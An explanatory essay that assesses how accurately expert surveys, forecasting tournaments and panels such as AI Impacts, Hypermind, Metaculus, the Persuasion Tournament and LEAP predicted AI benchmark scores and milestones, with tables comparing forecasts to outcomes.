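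The forecast date is still untested because the event has not happened. Astral Codex Ten judges the forecast against the current consensus, which favors earlier dates, and reports that putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's model moves its date to about 2030. Growth rates may not explain the whole change. In *takeoff speeds update crunch time*, another update of Davidson's model, faster growth in effective compute moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The date reached about 2030 only after the update also assumed that AI could already automate some research tasks in 2024, which is harder to measure than compute.

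Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as most forecasters in the retrospective now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model treated the improvement in efficiency and the fall in the price of compute as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Letting yearly efficiency growth vary from 30% to 200% would have spread the forecast over roughly a decade, even with everything else unchanged.

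## How well did surveys of AI researchers predict milestones?

Surveys ask researchers directly when AI will be able to do something, so they don't need the estimates of inputs such as compute and efficiency that scaling laws and experience curves do. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 dates for narrow tasks were about right on average, but researchers answering the same questions in 2022 gave dates that were much too late. In mathematics, all four surveys gave dates more than ten years too late.

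### The four surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and got 352 replies (a response rate of 21%) and 738 replies (17%). For 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part after testing recruitment with and without payment, and got 2,778 replies (15%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, whose results came out in 2026.

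The questions hardly changed between surveys. Each had a list of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay or beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The list had 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 by 2023. In 2023 each respondent received four of the tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This makes the forecasts hard to score. A milestone may remain unmet only because no lab tried to reach it, and one that a lab has reached may have been feasible up to a year earlier.

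The surveys also asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when the same would be true of every occupation.

### From three numbers to one curve

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the 2023 survey answers into a forecast. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person's answers gave three points on a curve of probability against time.

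The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, giving a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, then averaged the curves at each year. For example, if two people's curves are at 10% and 70% in 2040, their average for that year is 40%. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes one bad case in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed. The method used to combine respondents' forecasts matters much more. His table compares the original method with a version that pools the two questions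 about human-level AI and takes the median curve instead of the mean.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much more confident that readers should see how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

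### What the wording changes

Anyone who expects machines to do every task by some date should expect them to do every occupation soon after. But in the 2023 survey, the published dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the earlier surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they mention that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that the occupations question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

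Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. On the tasks question in 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weight the two groups equally because they can't tell which is more accurate.

The score for a past forecast depends on which group's answers are used. In 2016, one group gave machines a 50% chance of doing an image classification task by about 2020, while the other gave them a 50% chance by 2026. A machine did it in 2021, so the first group's date was about a year too early and the second's was five years too late. Published scorings use the first group's answers.

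### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The best-known scoring of these forecasts is *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (Asterisk, 2023). He found that six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast, and six had come later or had not yet happened. Only one, beating the best Angry Birds players, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would do this by 2022, and it hadn't.

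Another evaluation, from early 2023, assigned probabilities to all 32 tasks and found a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The median forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and ten were. Making every forecast 1.5 times slower would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them 1.5 times faster would have worsened it to 0.29, so the overall pace was about right.

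The two scorings differ on one task, the high-school history essay. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023. The other grader could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Counting the task as achieved worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, which is hardly better than forecasting 50% for every task. The other grader also changed two verdicts after publishing. One was on the strategy game StarCraft, where the dispute was whether "the best" players meant professionals in general or the single best player.

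The score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks. AI mastered nine of the 32 tasks, or 28%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers knew roughly how many tasks AI would master, but their predictions of which ones barely improved their score. The grading put them at a slight disadvantage because it rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. They did have some idea of the order, since randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks gave a worse score of 0.31 in the one shuffle that the grader tried.

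### The same questions in 2022

The 2022 survey's forecasts were poor. Alexander counted nine milestones that had been reached by the time he wrote, all earlier than the survey's median forecasts. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Some of these milestones had been reached before the survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the median forecast in the 2022 survey put that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something already done meant something harder. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the expected and actual order of milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

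The table shows ten milestones. Dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the medians Alexander used, and dates from the 2023 survey come from the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues, so small differences between the last two surveys mean little. "By 2033" means the curve reached 50% within ten years.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2019 |
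| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | by 2033 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | by 2033 | not by 2023 |
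| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | by 2033 | not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | – | – | 2050 | 2026 |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted milestones in language, code and mathematics too late, and milestones in games and robotics too early. These errors can cancel out in an average and make the forecasts look well calibrated, but the result depends on the list of milestones, and a list with more robotics would have made the same researchers seem too optimistic.

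### A thirteen-year shift in one year

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers' forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved to 2047, and the date for machines doing every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider pool of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to be the reason for the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to opinion.

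Researchers seem to have shortened their near and distant forecasts by similar proportions, though the dates for narrow tasks moved by fewer years. Of the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because a year had passed between the surveys, the average wait fell by two years, a 40% cut for a task that was five years off in 2022. The wait for machines doing every task fell from 38 years to 24, a 37% cut. Similar cuts are what one would expect if researchers had revised their general sense of speed rather than reconsidered each task.

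### Mathematics

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected the two mathematical milestones to take the longest of all 39 tasks. They predicted that AI would be able to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. They expected it to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years.

The researchers were no more hopeful in a December 2024 survey, three months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Todd reports that their median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

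AI has met the theorem milestone too. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026 would meet it by any reading. So would a proof that Jack Clark describes in his newsletter, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The AI system had that proof complete on the third day of its run, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

Two events that the researchers placed decades away happened within three years of the 2023 survey. An event well before its median date doesn't by itself prove bad calibration, because the median is only the middle of a range, but both of these forecasts were too late. Other experts also expected slower progress than occurred, though their forecasts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asks its members new questions every month, and the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a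 Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

### Did the wrong people answer?

Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had a response rate of 15%, so the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. One commenter objected that researchers with no worries about AI had probably not opened the survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the answers might be biased towards alarm. Both objections are mainly about the questions on human extinction, but the same bias could affect the predicted dates, since people who think AI is dangerous may also expect milestones to come soon.

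Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. She also cited an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys of more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. Another survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

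The organisers also compared people who answered in 2023 with people who didn't. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. This last group expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Reweighting would have reduced the 28-year error but could not have removed it, because the groups' forecasts were only 11 years apart.

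Grace's defence of the sample is convincing, but she says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The first weakness she lists is that the forecasts changed with the wording of the questions. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide how to regulate it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding.

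### Why the dates drift

Forecasters have long joked that human-level AI is always about 30 years away, which Alexander calls Platt's law after Charles Platt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar pattern in past predictions, which tend to put it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made, though there is little data. The 2024 median forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem was 30 years away.

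Alexander found that in the six years between the first two surveys, the forecast date for the median narrow task slipped by three years. If respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, their forecasts will look accurate when progress happens to match that number, as it did after 2016, and inaccurate when progress speeds up.

The answers look like round-number guesses. In 2016 the median forecast for 15 of the 32 tasks was exactly ten years, including those for a robot that wins a 5-kilometre race and a program that writes a simple sorting algorithm. In 2022 the median for 16 of the 32 was exactly five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance that all labour is automated, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

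Respondents have little time to make better forecasts, because the whole survey takes about 15 minutes and each milestone requires three numbers. Most have also never had to forecast such things. Someone who designs vision systems may know no more than an interested outsider about when AI will write a bestseller.

Survey respondents also get no feedback, because nobody scores their individual forecasts. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents, about 6%, had also answered in 2016. A researcher whose 2016 forecast was off by ten years would not have been told and probably wasn't asked again. Panels that survey the same people repeatedly and score their forecasts are meant to fix this.

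Respondents also seem to judge the future by the systems they have used. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and its few-shot results showed one general model doing many language tasks. Yet in the summer of 2022, respondents' forecast for when machines could do every task was only a year earlier than in 2016, and the median researcher thought AI was ten years from giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer. The forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT came out and millions of people could try it. Karpathy's 2011 guess about CIFAR-10 went wrong in the same way. Surveying hundreds of researchers averages out individual errors but doesn't remove an error that most of them share.

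## How well did forecasting tournaments predict benchmark scores?

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys spent a few minutes on their answers and never learned how well they had done. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems by asking for probabilities about exact outcomes, scoring the answers and usually paying for accuracy. Entrants still underestimated most of the AI benchmark scores they were asked about between 2021 and 2026, some by a wide margin. On those questions, people with excellent records of predicting world events generally did worse than AI specialists. The best results came from a one-year survey for 2025, partly because of good timing.

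### Hypermind's first year

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. He asked for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something-Something v2. Adversarial CIFAR-10 used photographs with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, and Something-Something v2 tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could also check whether they were overconfident.

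For June 2022, the combined forecasts were 12.7% on MATH, 57.1% on MMLU, 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered photographs) and 73.0% on Something-Something v2 (video). The actual scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU, both far into the upper tails of the crowd's forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on Something-Something v2 and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10.

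Unlucky timing made the MATH forecast look worse. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day of the deadline, and the best published score before then was 6.9%. The forecast of 12.7% was too low by 1.9 in log-odds, but it would have been too high by 0.7 if the deadline had been a day earlier.

The forecasts for later years are harder to excuse. The crowd did not expect MATH scores to pass 50% until June 2025, three years after they did. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a special interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave a score above 50.3% only about a one-in-four chance.

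Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution entrants could submit, which may have made the crowd look too confident. Eli Lifland, who forecast on all four benchmarks, thought the limit might have hurt his MMLU forecast. On MATH, he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Specialists might well have done no better than the crowd. Steinhardt had been surprised that the crowd expected so much progress on MATH, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for machines.

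### The second year

By June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published forecasts in July 2022, soon after Minerva came out. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. On the day he published, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was similar but a little more optimistic. Steinhardt ranked it about level with his own.

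Hypermind's forecasters did worse despite having an extra month. The MATH result was inside the range they forecast, but the MMLU result was far outside theirs for the second year in a row. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give about 74%. The median was 0.9 below the actual score in log-odds, about twice the first year's error.

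One entrant thought Hypermind did poorly partly because its traders seemed less well informed. The site also plotted current scores beside the questions, which the entrant thought may have led uninformed traders to guess lower. The same entrant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

Steinhardt had also recorded where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He was right that MMLU scores would rise mainly because models got bigger. On MATH he named most of the sources of improvement, but forgot that bigger models usually also get more training data. He also hadn't considered that a new record might come from a model with less specialised training than the last one. The 2023 record-holder, a version of GPT-4, had extra training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's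 26 billion.

The forecasters were accurate partly because the rules banned calculators. In August 2023, weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the ban would have excluded it. The ban kept the test closer to problem-solving, since a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers until one fits. A forecaster who ignored the ban and predicted 84% would have received a worse score despite having a better idea of what AI could do that summer.

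### Metaculus's AI tournament

Metaculus had been running a larger contest since 2019, when the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned it to forecast AI progress. The contest offered prize money and had 111 questions, which covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Open Philanthropy later published an analysis of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

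Across all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no bias on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as the 2016 survey's errors on games and language did. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could have been due to chance.

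Some of the other questions had little to do with AI, so the results don't necessarily show that AI's wider influence lags behind its test performance. For example, the supercomputers covered by some of the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

The tournament's accuracy was unimpressive. Metaculus uses a log score, which rewards forecasters for putting a high probability close to the true value. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on the site as a whole, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead. Questions with more forecasters didn't score better either, although every question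 had at least 25.

The biggest misses included text and image benchmarks. The analysis found no near misses among them, such as a paper published the day before a deadline, so Minerva's timing was an unusual excuse for a miss. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, which mixed top forecasters with AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions and showed no bias, but it had too few questions to check benchmarks separately.

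### The Persuasion Tournament

The best comparison between AI specialists and skilled general forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting contest run for the US government. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their questions had answers by the middle of 2025. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for accuracy.

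The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
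| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances that progress would be at least as fast as it was, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts on all four questions. But all four outcomes depend largely on the general ability of language models, so their forecasts were closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

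Minerva came out while participants were making their first forecasts. At that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, and one cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. In August 2023, with another year of evidence, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

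The experts' lead on AI did not carry over to the tournament as a whole. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts seem to expect faster progress in their own fields than other people do, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI benchmarks but less accurate for hydrogen.

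Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right group. The median forecast of all participants was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The mix of questions helped those rules, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

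### A one-year survey that did well

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey's 421 respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped publish the results a year later. The benchmarks included RE-Bench, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert. They also included Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions, and OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document.

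| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later raised the recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6%. In log-odds, the OSWorld forecast was 0.6 too low, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 0.5 too high, and the Cybench forecast was off by 1.0.

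The forecasts were accurate partly because OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, in late December 2024, while the survey was still open. Before the announcement, respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than o3's score. The 40% forecast therefore depended on respondents who had seen the twelvefold jump and raised their estimates.

The organisers also gave respondents the current scores and asked about a date only a year away, which leaves less room for surprises than a forecast for 2030. The respondents followed AI closely too. Epoch AI found that 73% had some professional or academic experience of it, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

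Less committed forecasters also foresaw RE-Bench's rise. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), many experts and superforecasters already expected the benchmark to be saturated by 2027. The 2025 result warrants some caution because Google's Gemini 3 Pro set it on only five of the seven tasks. Some survey respondents predicted more than 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores, so they probably had not checked what scores were possible.

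The Cybench forecast was too low for several reasons. Some respondents wrote that the puzzles were hard and did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that was good at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny. The organisers also listed the best score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. Starting from 45%, the same gain in log-odds would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated figure could account for nearly half of the 20-point error.

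On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause because it thought only 5–10% had errors. OpenAI's audit later suggested that about 16% did, which makes faulty problems a better explanation. Respondents may have judged the models correctly but failed to account for flaws in the test.

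The same people were much less accurate about AI companies' revenue than about benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low even though most of them expected AI to transform the world.

Twenty-two forecasters also answered the FrontierMath question on Metaculus, and their latest estimate was 42.4%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*. Their estimate is weaker evidence of foresight than the survey because Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers during the year.

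### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its most ambitious exercise, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), in June 2025. LEAP has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute pays each expert up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy. In the early surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, several times as long per question as respondents to AI Impacts' surveys. Members forecast a benchmark score by giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

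| Question | Asked | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task done with 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

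The FrontierMath score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts. The median expert expected it to take more than five years to reach 75%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In the first nine months of 2026 alone, the score rose by 3.1 in log-odds. Members of the public expected 50% by 2030. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and the September 2026 score had already passed the median 2030 forecasts of about three-quarters of them. Epoch AI's revisions to the problems are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

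The programming result is less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's 2030 figure just after the survey ended. A reader pointed out that this score came from solving five of 15 problems. Several earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems.

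On a set of 15 problems, each is worth 6.7 percentage points, and a score of 33% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 58%. The question also counted the best score on any of the benchmark's changing sets, which favours lucky runs. A panellist who predicted 14% expected about two correct answers, which was a poor forecast of the best of many attempts, even if models improved more slowly than the jump suggests.

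The panel's most recent test is its forecast of task length. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task a model can complete four times out of five, so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

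The superforecasters' median forecast implies that the horizon would double every 209 days, almost exactly METR's long-run rate and much slower than its recent one. At the long-run rate, the horizon would reach the more distant milestone of eight hours in about September 2027. The median forecasts for that milestone were later: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public.

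### Who was too slow, and who was too fast?

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP member. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done well by assuming that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

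Todd's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath were higher than most but still too low. He expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% a year earlier. His prediction of 32% for FrontierMath was also exceeded within months. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where his prediction of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on course. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his own intervals, and the two that missed predicted far too little progress.

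He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster rate continued. He also underestimated how big a step it is to go from 2% to 4%. By his own account, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

His first mistake was a reasonable hedge at the time. A forecaster who gives two trends equal odds should put the median somewhere between them, but that median will be wrong whichever trend continues. A wider distribution with real weight on both trends fixes this. His second mistake was arithmetical, and working in log-odds avoids it.

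AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that described a very rapid takeoff, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace it described. A July 2026 update raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16 to 18 months. This error is smaller than LEAP's on FrontierMath, though the two are not strictly comparable because the AI 2027 figure averages many measures and the LEAP figure covers a single test.

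Todd's scoring has its own bias, because he wrote it to argue that people underestimate AI. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were among the worst misses, but forecasters did well on some other questions. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees there hasn't been one.

### The superforecasters' side

Superforecasters made their reputation forecasting politics and world events, where sudden change is rare and assuming that things will stay much the same usually works. That habit hurts their accuracy on benchmarks, where scores can go from almost nothing to near the maximum in two years. But superforecasters have objected to how other people describe their views of AI.

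The sharpest dispute is over ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a LEAP survey by calling superforecasters the "most bullish" group, because their median date for AI to beat the benchmark's human score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replied that the summary left out caveats from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it provides superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies.

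Its main point is that many superforecasters expected an early win for AI for reasons that have little to do with skill. The human score comes from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where AI systems benefit from having more data. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. These reasons affect what a win would mean, but they don't make 2028 a worse forecast of when one would happen, which is what the survey asked.

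AI then improved faster than Good Judgment's post suggested. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdraws his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He cites the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In a separate Metaculus contest, the gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots shrank from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the 0.26 gap is not statistically significant. Matching human forecasters is not the same as beating them, but the superforecasters' date of 2028 now looks the most accurate of the three groups' dates, on the benchmark that superforecasters knew best.

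Forecasts can also depend heavily on the wording of a question. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave it 2%. He had checked the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, and found that at least two years must pass between publication and recognition, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Mayland's 2% should therefore still score well under these rules, though it now looks far too low as a forecast of what AI could do.

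His forecasts for later dates were much higher than the panel's. He gave 40% for 2030, while the median superforecaster gave about 20%. His main reason was that the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. He said he didn't know whether progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful guide.

LEAP's organisers originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match, which is not the same as its probability. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The mistake does not affect the panel's record on benchmarks, because FrontierMath forecasts don't need to be converted from shares of panel members into probabilities.

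### Did practice help?

The evidence on whether forecasters improve with practice is mixed, partly because few people have answered similar questions in successive years. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH in their second year but got worse on MMLU. The superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament raised their MATH forecasts after Minerva's release, but their final forecasts were still far too low. Forecasters in Metaculus's prize tournament scored worse than those in the smaller series before it, but the questions and the people were different.

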